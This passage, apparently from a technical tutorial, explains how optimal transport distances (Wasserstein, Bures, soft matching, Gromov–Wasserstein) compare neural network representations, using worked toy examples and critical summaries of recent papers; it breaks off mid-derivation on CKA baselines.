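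### Sliced distances

Sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut in higher dimensions. It projects both clouds onto a random direction, sorts the projected values, computes the one-dimensional W2², and averages the result over many directions. Muzellec's thesis attributes the recent popularity of such methods in machine learning to how little computation sorting requires.

For A and B, the distance between the projections depends heavily on the direction. Along the first axis, A's values are 2, 2, −2 and −2 and B's are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the distance is 1. Along the diagonal, both models have the same four values, so the distance is 0. The squared distance averages 0.73 over all directions, and the sliced distance is the square root of that average, 0.85, compared with 1.41 for W2.

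Sliced distances are smaller because a projection keeps only part of each movement. In d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of a movement's squared length, so the squared sliced distance is at most W2²/d. This bound depends on d, so sliced distances for layers of different widths are not directly comparable.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Another shortcut keeps all the dimensions but blurs the coupling. Entropic regularisation adds a penalty, ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, which favours couplings that spread mass over many destinations. The best coupling then has the form

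Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²/ε).

Only the row factors uᵢ and the column factors vⱼ are unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales the rows of K so that they have the right sums, then does the same for the columns. Rescaling the columns slightly changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the sums are right. Marco Cuturi proposed this method for machine learning in 2013. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that solving the dual problem, a reformulation in terms of the scaling factors, gives exactly the same steps. Each round takes about n² operations and consists of matrix–vector products, which graphics processors compute quickly.

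For A and B, all the rows and columns of K have the same sum, so a single rescaling gives the exact solution. The table shows the transport cost of the resulting coupling, without the penalty.

| ε | A to B | A to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 6.30 | 3.42 |
| very large | 10 | 10 |

A large ε inflates the transport cost and makes a cloud look different from itself. With a very large ε, mass spreads evenly over all destinations, so A is as far from itself as from B. A common correction subtracts the average of two costs, from A to itself and from B to itself. A small ε gives a more accurate answer but usually needs more rounds, and the entries of K can become too small for the computer to represent.

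### A formula for Gaussians

If each cloud is roughly Gaussian, there is no need to search for a coupling. In one dimension, the optimal way to turn a Gaussian with standard deviation s into one with the same mean and standard deviation r is to stretch the line around that mean by a factor of r/s, which gives W2² = (s − r)².

In more than one dimension, the derivation uses a theorem that Yann Brenier published in 1991. If the first distribution has a density, the optimal plan sends each point x to a single destination, and this map is the gradient of a convex function. A linear map Tx is such a gradient only if the matrix T is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Such a map can stretch and shrink space along perpendicular axes but can't rotate it.

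Let P and Q now be Gaussians with mean zero and covariances Σ_P and Σ_Q, and write Σ^{1/2} for the matrix square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ. Peyré's derivation has four steps:

1. If x has covariance Σ_P, then Tx has covariance TΣ_PT. T must therefore satisfy TΣ_PT = Σ_Q.
2. Multiplying both sides by Σ_P^{1/2} on the left and right gives (Σ_P^{1/2} T Σ_P^{1/2})² = Σ_P^{1/2} Σ_Q Σ_P^{1/2}.
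3. A matrix with no negative eigenvalues has only one such square root, so Σ_P^{1/2} T Σ_P^{1/2} = (Σ_P^{1/2} Σ_Q Σ_P^{1/2})^{1/2}.
4. The average of ‖x − Tx‖² is tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q − 2 tr(TΣ_P), and tr(TΣ_P) equals the trace of the matrix in step 3.

The result is the squared Bures distance between the two covariance matrices:

Bures² = tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q − 2 tr[(Σ_P^{1/2} Σ_Q Σ_P^{1/2})^{1/2}].

If the means differ, W2² also includes the squared distance between them. When both covariances are diagonal, the formula reduces to the sum of squared differences between the standard deviations. For A and B, with covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), this gives (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2, the same result as the matching by hand. The map T halves the first unit and doubles the second, so it sends (2, 1) to (1, 2), as before.

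The formula is exact for A and B because this linear map carries one set of points onto the other. In general it gives only a lower bound. Peyré and Cuturi cite a 1990 result by Gelbrich that W2 between any two distributions is at least W2 between Gaussians with the same means and covariances. This bound can be far below the actual distance. For example, the four points (2√2, 0), (−2√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2) have the same mean and covariance as model A, so the Gaussian distance between them and A is 0, but the actual W2 is 1.71, more than the distance from A to B.

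### Back to one direction at an angle

The final formula has no inverse or determinant, so it also works when a Gaussian is flat in some directions. Take the two models from the KL example that each vary along one direction, with variance 4 and an angle t between the directions. Their covariances are 4uuᵀ and 4vvᵀ, where u and v have length 1 and uᵀv = cos t. The square root of the first is 2uuᵀ, so

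Σ_P^{1/2} Σ_Q Σ_P^{1/2} = 16 cos²t uuᵀ.

The square root of this matrix has trace 4|cos t|, and therefore

W2² = 4 + 4 − 8|cos t| = 8(1 − |cos t|).

| Angle t | W2 | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 1° | 0.035 | infinite |
| 10° | 0.35 | infinite |
| 45° | 1.53 | infinite |
| 90° | 2.83 | infinite |

W2 grows smoothly with the angle because a small turn moves each point only slightly. The absolute value is needed because turning a line by 180° gives the same line, so the distance shrinks again beyond 90°.

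### Rotated coordinates and swapped inputs

W2 fixes the problem of non-overlapping clouds, but it still ranks models B and C in the wrong order by distance from A. B is 1.41 from A, even though it is only a rotation of A. C swaps two of A's inputs, but the two clouds contain the same four points, so the distance between them is 0.

W2's sensitivity to rotation also affects averages. A Wasserstein barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared W2 to a set of distributions. The barycentre of A's and B's Gaussians has a standard deviation of 1.5 in every direction, so it is round, although both originals are twice as wide in one direction as in the other. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with two elongated Gaussians at different angles.

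Minimising W2 over all rotations of one cloud would reduce the distance between A and B to 0, but the distance between A and C would still be 0. Detecting the swap requires using the pairing.

Neither limitation matters when both clouds come from the same layer and their points are not paired. Fréchet inception distance, for example, passes two sets of images through one network and applies the Gaussian formula to the activations. *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that this compares two sets of inputs in one network, while representational comparison usually involves two networks and one set of inputs.

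### The Bures formula applied to inputs instead of units

The Bures formula accepts any two symmetric matrices of the same size with no negative eigenvalues. One choice is the covariance matrix XᵀX/n, which has a row and a column for each unit. Another is XXᵀ, which has a row and a column for each input. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) prove in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the Bures distance between XXᵀ and YYᵀ equals the Procrustes distance between X and Y.

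The proof compares the two formulas term by term. The squared Procrustes distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The first two terms match those in the Bures formula because tr(XXᵀ) = ‖X‖², and likewise for Y. The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change its nonzero eigenvalues, so XXᵀYYᵀ and (XXᵀ)^{1/2} YYᵀ (XXᵀ)^{1/2}, the matrix inside the Bures formula, have the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀYYᵀX. The sums of their square roots are therefore equal, so the last terms match too.

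In the table, both kinds of matrix are divided by n = 4 to put them on the same scale. A\* is again the rescaled copy of A.

| Matrices in the Bures formula | A and B | A and C | A and A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between inputs, XXᵀ/n | 0 | 1.41 | 3 |
| Between units, XᵀX/n | 1.41 | 0 | 3 |

Doubling the first row gives the Procrustes distances found earlier (0, 2.83 and 6). The second row is W2 between the fitted Gaussians. Rotating the units leaves XXᵀ unchanged but generally changes XᵀX, and reordering the inputs does the reverse. The same formula therefore gives a paired comparison that ignores rotation when applied to XXᵀ, but an unpaired one that is sensitive to rotation when applied to XᵀX. A paper that reports a "Bures distance" should state which matrices it used.

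The Procrustes distance is also a transport distance, because it equals W2 between the output distributions of random linear readouts like Schütt's if the readout weights have variance 1. W2 doesn't require the noise that Schütt had to add.

Because XXᵀ is n × n, this form of the distance also works for layers of different widths without padding. Harvey and colleagues show that it agrees with the padded version and satisfies the triangle inequality. As the number of inputs grows, XXᵀ grows too, but the matrices between units stay the same size and converge once divided by n. As the number of units grows, the matrices between inputs stay the same size and converge once divided by the number of units. The distance, suitably scaled, therefore converges in both cases.

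### Bures similarity and CKA

Linear CKA also compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ, but treats them as ordinary lists of numbers. Harvey and colleagues compare linear CKA with normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which equals the cosine of the Procrustes angle. In their simulations with random matrices, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three.

They prove that if XXᵀ and YYᵀ have ranks r and q, then

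CKA/√(rq) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(r, q) × CKA.

These limits are loose for wide layers. If both ranks are 100 and CKA is 0.5, they allow any NBS from 0.07 to 1. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that a rotation would align the two models well.

CKA is closer to NBS if we first take the square roots of both matrices. The result never exceeds NBS, and it equals NBS when the two square roots commute (give the same product in either order). The square roots for A and C commute, so the score falls from 0.94 to 0.8, which is the Procrustes cosine. Harvey and colleagues advise judging case by case whether the simpler Euclidean comparison is good enough, and don't claim that Bures geometry is always better.

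### Networks with noisy responses

So far, each input has produced a single point, but in some networks the same input produces different activations each time. This is true of neurons in the brain and of variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each image as a Gaussian distribution. Researchers usually compare such networks by their mean responses, which ignores the size and direction of the noise.

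Duong and colleagues extend Procrustes distance to these networks. Let F(z) and G(z) be the two networks' response distributions for input z, and let G(z)Q be the second after a rotation or reflection Q. The stochastic shape distance is

d² = the smallest possible average over inputs of W2²(F(z), G(z)Q),

with the same Q for every input. The comparison is paired across inputs, because F(z) is always compared with G(z). Within one input it is unpaired, which makes sense because one network's tenth noisy response has no connection to the other's tenth. As the noise shrinks to nothing, W2 becomes the ordinary distance between two points and d becomes the Procrustes distance divided by √n. Total variation would instead approach a constant that doesn't depend on how far apart the points are.

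Estimates of W2 from samples converge slowly in high dimensions, so Duong and colleagues approximate each response distribution by a Gaussian. W2² is then the sum of the squared distance between the means and the squared Bures distance between the noise covariances. They weight these two terms by α and 2 − α, so the result depends only on the means when α = 2, depends only on the noise when α = 0, and gives W2 when α = 1. They also offer energy distance, which converges faster and needs no Gaussian assumption. It is the average distance between responses from different networks, minus half the average distance between responses within each network.

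Comparing only the means or only the noise can miss a difference that comparing them together detects. For example, if we add noise of variance 1 to the first unit of one copy of model A and to the second unit of another copy, their mean responses are still identical, so comparing only the means gives a distance of 0. Comparing only the noise also gives 0, because a 90° rotation aligns the two noise directions. With α = 1, the same rotation must be applied to both the means and the noise. The distance is smallest at a rotation of about 11°, where it is 1.34.

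Duong and colleagues found the same thing with 99 artificial two-unit networks, arranged in a grid by the size and correlation of their noise. The networks' mean responses were the same up to rotation. A two-dimensional map of the distances with α = 1 reproduced the grid, but CKA, CCA, and the means-only and noise-only distances couldn't recover it.

They then compared recordings from the primary visual cortex of 31 mice. The animals differed about as much in their noise as in their mean responses, and the two kinds of difference were only weakly correlated. The noise differed more than the means when the mice saw striped patterns, and less when they saw natural scenes. This reversal could be partly due to the number of images, because a rotation can fit the means for 6 patterns more closely than the means for 119 scenes.

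A similar reversal appeared in 1,800 VAEs trained on images of simple shapes. Untrained VAEs differed more in their noise, while trained ones differed more in their means. Duong and colleagues suggest that the ratio of the two distances might indicate how complex a representation is, but leave this for later work.

The VAEs covered six training objectives, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. A network's training setup could often be predicted from its nearest neighbours, and many of these predictions were more accurate when the distance included the noise. Even the random seed was often predictable. Duong and colleagues take this result as a warning about interpreting the learned features, which partly reflect the seed.

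The last experiment used 339 image classifiers trained with noise added to patches of their images. These networks are deterministic, so the researchers added noise to the test images and measured how it spread through the network. At a low level of test noise, the noise-only distance arranged the networks in a rough grid by patch size and training noise. The means-only distance produced a clearly different map. With α = 1, which weights the two parts equally, the map looked much like the means-only one. Equal weighting can therefore hide the structure that the noise-only distance captures, so it helps to compute the two parts separately before combining them.

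## What if the two representations have different units or dimensions?

The Wasserstein distance between two clouds of activations is undefined if the layers have different widths, and it means little if their units don't correspond. Researchers handle these cases by transporting units instead of inputs, by comparing only the distances within each cloud, or by mapping both clouds into a shared space.

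### Matching units by their responses

Each column of X lists one unit's responses to the n inputs, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. When two layers receive the same inputs, their units are all points in the same space, even if one layer has more units than the other. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) defines the distance between two layers as W2 between these two clouds of points, with each layer's mass split equally among its units. The comparison is paired by input, because entry 3 of every column is a response to input 3. The distance stays the same if a layer's units are reordered, but it can change if the layer's representation is rotated.

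Models A and B have two units each, so each unit has a mass of 1/2. A's first unit is identical to B's second. That leaves A's second unit, (1, −1, 1, −1), to be paired with B's first, (−1, 1, −1, 1), and the squared distance between them is 16. The soft matching distance between A and B is therefore √(16/2) ≈ 2.83. A and C have the same first unit, and the squared distance between their second units is 8, so their soft matching distance is √(8/2) = 2.

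C is closer to A than B is, but only because B's first unit has its sign reversed. If we also allow sign flips, the distance from A to B falls to 0 and the distance from A to C stays at 2. Sign flips are harmless for tanh units but not for ReLU units.

When two layers have the same number of units, d, the best plan matches them one to one, and √d times the soft matching distance is the smallest Frobenius distance that any reordering of the units can achieve. When the layers have different numbers of units, some units must split their mass. Model D has a single unit, identical to A's first. The best plan matches half of its mass to A's first unit and half to A's second, so the distance is √10 ≈ 3.16. By this measure, D is further from A than B or C is.

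Duplicating every unit of A, however, gives a model at a soft-matching distance of 0 from A, because each pair of duplicates has the same total mass as the original unit. The Procrustes distance between the two models is 1.85. Soft matching therefore compares the proportion of a layer's units that have each response pattern, and ignores their absolute number.

A simpler method pairs each unit with its most correlated partner in the other network and averages the correlations. Khosla and Williams show that this can mislead when the networks have different widths. They take two three-unit networks that are uncorrelated with each other, and a six-unit network that contains copies of both. The simple average gives a perfect score when either small network is paired with the large one, which wrongly suggests that the small networks are alike. The correlation version of soft matching gives 0.5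 for each pair, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small network.

Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether separately trained image classifiers develop similar individual units. They gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation and recomputed the score at each step. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference on average. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. Rotation also lowered the score when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training images.

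Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with functional MRI scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. When they predicted the scans with linear regression, every combination of model and brain region ranked about the same. With soft matching, convolutional networks fitted the ventral stream, a pathway associated with object recognition, better than transformers did. All the models fitted this pathway better than the other two pathways tested. Khosla and Williams count this in the measure's favour because it agrees with what researchers expected, but this is a weak test because the expectation could be wrong. The brain "units" are also voxels, small volumes that each contain many neurons.

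Two layers can have a low soft matching score even if they contain the same information. A layer can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, which is called *superposition*. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two models may arrange the same features differently across their units, which affects any measure that depends on single units. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) therefore computes soft matching alongside Procrustes alignment and an unrestricted linear map. If soft matching is low and Procrustes alignment is high, the layers differ in their choice of axes.

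### Matching layers as well

To compare whole networks, researchers usually find the most similar layer in the second network for each layer in the first. Several layers may then choose the same partner while others are left out, and starting from the second network may give different pairs. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers at once:

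1. For every pair of layers, find the cheapest soft matching of their units, using a cost that is low when two units' responses are highly correlated.
2. Put these costs in a table with one row per layer of the first network and one column per layer of the second.
3. Find the cheapest coupling of the layers themselves, in which each of the first network's L layers sends out a mass of 1/L and each of the second network's M layers receives 1/M.

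If the networks have the same number of layers, some optimal coupling matches their layers one to one. Otherwise, a coupling can split the mass of a layer in the shallower network among several layers of the deeper one. To score the result, Shah and Khosla predict each unit's responses from the units matched to it and correlate the predictions with the real responses to held-out inputs.

They tried this on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 language models, using 2,552 prompts. As a control, they shuffled the coupling between layers but kept the matching of units within each pair of layers.

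| Pair of models | Multi-level | Layers shuffled | Best layer chosen separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

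The multi-level score is the highest in every row, but shuffling the layers lowers it by less than 0.05. In four of the six rows, the shuffled version beats the separately chosen layers, so part of the advantage must come from something other than finding the right layers. Averaging is one likely source, because both the multi-level and the shuffled predictions can blend several layers, which cancels some noise.

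The couplings are better evidence for the method than the scores are. Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although the procedure doesn't require layers to stay in order. The pattern was much noisier when each layer's partner was chosen separately.

Brain scans gave a clearer result because the correct matches are known. Shah and Khosla treated seven visual areas as layers and compared four people. The multi-level coupling matched each area to the same area in the other person, and shuffling reduced the scores by 40–45%. Choosing areas separately did not recover the correct matches, but its scores were equal or slightly higher (0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.197 to 0.244), so a good prediction score does not guarantee a correct match.

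On ten pairs of vision transformers, the multi-level method beat separate matching only five times. Its worst result was 0.149, on a pair where separate matching scored 0.417. Shah and Khosla then allowed a rotation for each pair of layers, which raised the multi-level scores to between 0.58 and 0.85. With rotations, the multi-level method beat separate matching on all ten pairs, but that comparison may be too easy because adding rotations made separate matching worse on three pairs, once lowering its score from 0.624 to 0.283. A more flexible map should fit the training data at least as well, so the fitting procedure may have overfitted or stopped at a poor solution.

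The same idea extends to a third level, that of training checkpoints. Shah and Khosla coupled 154 checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-14M, a small language model, with 154 from another run. The coupling matched early checkpoints with early ones and late with late, which did not happen when they picked a match for each checkpoint separately.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since each pair of layers requires solving a separate transport problem. Adding rotations required too much computation for the language models and the brain scans.

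### Comparing only the distances inside each cloud

Soft matching needs both layers to receive the same inputs. Gromov–Wasserstein distance doesn't, because it never compares a point in one space with a point in the other. Let D_X(i, k) be the distance between points i and k in the first space and D_Y(j, l) the distance between points j and l in the second. Then

GW² = the smallest possible value of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (D_X(i, k) − D_Y(j, l))² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ,

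where P is a coupling of the two clouds. If P sends i to j and k to l, the formula charges for any difference between the distance from i to k and the distance from j to l. As *Structure-Preserving Multi-View Embedding Using Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) notes, the two spaces need not have the same dimension, coordinates or features. Facundo Mémoli showed in 2011 that this is a proper metric if we treat two clouds as equal whenever a distance-preserving map turns one into the other.

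In each of models A, B and C, the four points form a rectangle with sides of 4 and 2, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is 0 both between A and B and between A and C. The distance is correctly unaffected by the rotation, but it does not reflect that C swaps two inputs.

If we know the pairing, we can fix the coupling so that each input is matched to itself. The formula then compares the two tables of distances entry by entry. The result is still 0 for A and B, but 0.33 for A and C, because inputs 1 and 3 are 4 apart in A and 4.47 apart in C.

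Scale also affects the distance, so a copy of A with all its activations doubled is at a distance of 3.16 from A. To remove this effect, some researchers first divide each table of distances by its mean. In the small example, this also hides the change made to a single unit in A\*, the copy of A with its second unit multiplied by 4. A\* forms a rectangle with sides of 4 and 8, which has the same proportions as A's, so after the division A, B, C and A\* are all at distance 0 from each other.

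Finding the best coupling is much harder than for W2, because the formula multiplies entries of P together. In the four-point example, the rectangle has four symmetries, so the formula gives 0 for four different couplings between A and B. In an ordinary transport problem, an equal blend of several best couplings is also a best coupling. Here, the blend spreads every point's mass evenly over all four destinations, and the formula gives 6.29. Solvers that improve a coupling step by step can therefore stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and the distance they return may be too large. Cai and Lim note that the problem tends to be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

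*Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) proposes a substitute that avoids searching for this coupling. The method repeatedly draws a few random points from each cloud and records a table of the distances between points from the same cloud. It then compares the two collections of tables using ordinary Wasserstein distance. The result is close to Gromov–Wasserstein distance when each draw has enough points to represent the clouds well. With only two points per draw, the method compares two histograms of pairwise distances.

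### A test on networks with known stages

Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, used Gromov–Wasserstein distance to divide a network into groups of layers that do different jobs. They first tried it on transformers with three blocks, trained on a sum in three stages:

c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31, c = (c₂ + b) mod 17,

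where "mod 59" means the remainder after dividing by 59. In one network they trained the blocks one at a time, so they knew that the first block's output carried c₁ and the second block's output carried c₂. They then measured the distance from each of 93 places in the network to each of the three results.

The place closest to c₁ was the output of the first block, at a distance of 0.02, and the closest to c₂ was the output of the second block, at 0.03. For the final answer, nine places tied at about 0.04, including the outputs of the second and third blocks, so the measure located two of the three stages.

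Gao and colleagues also computed the distances among the 93 places and saw about three groups, which they compare to the three stages. However, the groups don't match the blocks, which each cover 31 consecutive places. The largest group covers about places 20 to 44 and 52 to 72, so it includes parts of all three blocks.

### The boundary in BERT

The next test used BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Before fine-tuning, all the blocks were close together. Afterwards, a boundary appeared near block 9, and a clustering algorithm separated blocks 1–8 from blocks 9–12. The boundary appeared with three different random seeds and remained when Gao and colleagues removed up to 95% of the weights, although removing weights shrank the distances. The last block began to differ after about 300 training steps, and blocks 9–11 followed.

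To check that the boundary matters, they froze the early blocks and fine-tuned only the later ones.

| Blocks fine-tuned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 97.87% |
| 8–12 | 97.47% |
| 9–12 | 97.43% |
| 10–12 | 97.19% |
| 11–12 | 96.7% |
| 12 only | 93.11% |

Freezing block 8 as well as the earlier ones lowers performance by only 0.04 percentage points, which fits the proposed boundary. But the loss grows with every further block frozen, and freezing block 11 causes by far the largest drop. The table supports the general idea that most of the adaptation happens in later blocks, but it doesn't single out block 9.

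As a second check, Gao and colleagues built a model with only four blocks, because four blocks had looked different on Yelp, and it reached 97.86%. This result is harder to interpret because they used the first four blocks of the original BERT, not the four that the distance had picked out. It may only mean that four blocks are enough for this task.

Linear CKA showed similar groups of blocks in BERT, with more variation inside each group, while canonical correlation analysis and several other measures showed no clear groups. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measured both CKA and Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the layers of a language model on 256 inputs, after dividing the distances by their mean. Gromov–Wasserstein distance was low where CKA was high. In these cases, Gromov–Wasserstein distance mostly agreed with CKA, which is easier to compute.

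Gao and colleagues found the same boundary in BERT with an even simpler statistic. They made a histogram of the distances between reviews in each block and compared the histograms of neighbouring blocks by KL divergence, which works well here because the histograms overlap. The divergence never exceeded 0.11 in the original BERT but reached 1.58 between blocks 8 and 9 of the fine-tuned model.

Gromov–Wasserstein distance differed most clearly from CKA on ResNet9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It divided the network's layers into three or four groups, whereas CKA showed gradual change throughout. Gao and colleagues prefer the sharper division because the jumps between groups coincide with visible changes in how the layers represent a picture of a ship. But one picture judged by eye is weak evidence, and the representations may well change gradually from layer to layer.

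The most serious limitation of Gromov–Wasserstein distance is that it doesn't use the known pairing between points. In a batch of 16 reviews, Gao and colleagues found that the couplings matched many reviews in one block to different reviews in another. They take this as a reason to prefer Gromov–Wasserstein distance over measures with a fixed pairing. But both blocks received the same reviews, so the correct pairing was known. A low distance with the wrong pairing shows that the two clouds have similar shapes, but it doesn't show that the two blocks treat each review similarly.

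### Projecting the wider cloud

We can also keep the coordinates and place both point clouds in one space. Cai and Lim do this for KL divergence by projecting and shifting the higher-dimensional distribution into the lower-dimensional space, then taking the smallest divergence over all such projections and shifts. The same construction works for W2.

We could just as naturally go in the other direction, considering every wider distribution that projects onto the narrower one and taking the nearest to the original wide distribution. Cai and Lim prove that both routes give the same distance. Projecting two distributions in the same way can't lengthen any movement between them, so projecting down never gives a larger distance than going up. Conversely, we can take the coupling for the best projection and apply the same movements to the full distribution, leaving the discarded coordinates as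 they are. This produces a wider distribution that projects onto the narrower one and is exactly the same distance from the original.

When one Gaussian covers a single unit, the distance is 0 if its standard deviation lies between the smallest and largest standard deviations of the higher-dimensional Gaussian. Otherwise, the distance is the gap between its standard deviation and the nearer of those two. Model A's Gaussian has standard deviations of 1 and 2, so its distance from a one-unit layer with a standard deviation of 3 is 1.

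The table compares this distance with the other two on the small models.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and A\* | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 2.83 | 2 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 1.03 |
| Cai–Lim with W2 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 0 |

Cai–Lim distance ignores the pairing, so it also gives 0 for A and C. It gives 0 for A and D because D is a projection of A, whereas Gromov–Wasserstein distance is above 0 because D is missing a unit. Like the subspace distance that ignores missing dimensions, Cai–Lim distance breaks the triangle inequality. A's first unit alone and A's second unit alone are both at distance 0 from A, but they are at distance 1 from each other. *Probability Metrics for Tropical Spaces of Different Dimensions* (2023) calls the distance a pseudo-metric, but a pseudo-metric normally has to satisfy the triangle inequality.

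*DC4L* (2023), which deals with changes in the data that a trained network receives, cites the zero Cai–Lim distance between a distribution and its projection as a sign that projecting preserves information. But the distance is zero for every such projection, including one that discards nearly all the variance, so it can't show that information was preserved. Cai–Lim distance is better suited to testing whether a narrow layer's distribution could be a projection of a wide layer's.

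### Features as clouds of hidden states

The features of sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Each feature has a direction in its own layer's space, so comparing directions from two distant layers means comparing vectors in different coordinates. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, describe a feature by the inputs that activate it instead:

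1. Find the positions in a large body of text where the feature is most active.
2. Give each position a weight proportional to the feature's activation there, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Represent each position by the hidden state at that same position in a chosen reference layer.
4. Compare two features by the Wasserstein distance between their weighted clouds.

Suppose model A is the reference layer. A feature that is equally active on inputs 1 and 3 has half its mass at (2, 1) and half at (−2, 1). A feature from another layer that is equally active on inputs 1 and 4 has half its mass at (2, 1) and half at (−2, −1). The transport plan with the least movement leaves one half in place and moves the other by 2, so the average movement is 1. The other layer's width and coordinates don't affect this distance, because only the feature's activations come from that layer. Multiplying a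 feature's activations by a constant doesn't change the distance either.

The method works because both layers process the same text, which provides the pairing that Gromov–Wasserstein distance discards. The result still depends on which layer is the reference. Cao and colleagues use the layer whose features they want to match as the reference, so matching in the opposite direction uses a different space and can give different pairs.

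They tested the method on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of layers, they took 100 features from one layer and found the nearest feature to each in the other. A language model wrote a caption for every feature, then judged whether the two captions in each match were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches it judged similar.

| Model and layers | Transport | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
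| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 27.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 11.6 |

The gains are large on Gemma but small on GPT-2. The test also favours the new method, because the captions describe the text that activates each feature, and the method matches features by that same text. Cao and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, in which they replaced each feature with its match and measured how well the language model still predicted text. The methods performed almost equally. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the loss was 2.74784 with transport and 2.74774 with a method that compares directions by their cosine. Transport's matches are easier to recognise as similar, but there is little sign that they are better substitutes.

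Cao and colleagues also used the distances to simplify circuits, which are diagrams of the features involved in a model's answer. They grouped 200 features into 20 clusters and tested whether a language model could use a caption for part of a cluster to identify the cluster's other members. On Gemma, the language model succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 62% for clusters based on distances between feature directions.

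When each feature is matched to its nearest feature, many features can share one match while others have none, as can happen when each unit is paired with its most correlated partner. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead computes one transport plan between all the features of two autoencoders trained at the same place in a model. Each feature's mass is its share of the total squared activation, and the transport cost between two features is low when they are active on the same inputs. Giving all features equal mass would turn this into soft matching.

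The transport plan helps when one autoencoder has a single feature that the other splits in two. If each half accounts for half of the original feature's squared activation, its similarity to the original is 0.71, and a nearest-feature rule would return one half and miss the other. The transport plan sends half of the original's mass to each. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for the case with only these three features. In a full dictionary, other features can take some of the same mass and change the plan.

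They also prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but always be active together. Whether two features count as the same therefore depends on whether the transport cost measures direction or co-activation, and optimal transport doesn't determine which to use.

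## How far do sample size and network width distort the scores?

Linear CKA between models A and C is 0.94, but with only four inputs, a score that high can easily arise by chance. To check, we can keep A fixed, assign C's four points to the inputs in each of the 24 possible orders, and recompute the score for each. The average score estimates the null baseline, which is the score a measure gives two unrelated representations.

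The table also includes nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations, averaged over all inputs. Here k = 1.

| Score | A and C | Average over all orders | Orders that score at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | 0.49 | 8 of 24 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12 of 24 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.50 | 0.67 | 24 of 24 |
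| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 8 of 24 |

A third of the 24 orders reach a CKA of 0.94, and the canonical correlation score is below its baseline. Even the CKA of 1 between A and B is weak evidence of similarity, because 4 of the orders also give 1.

### Why wide layers look alike

Real comparisons use far more than four inputs, but their layers also have far more than two units. Suppose X and Y are unrelated, and the units within each layer are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. For one unit from each layer, with responses xᵢ and yᵢ, the sample covariance is S/(n − 1), where

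S = Σxᵢyᵢ − (Σxᵢ)(Σyᵢ)/n.

S is zero on average, but CKA adds up squared covariances, and squares can't cancel. Expanding S² gives three terms:

- (Σxᵢyᵢ)² averages n, because only products of an input with itself survive.
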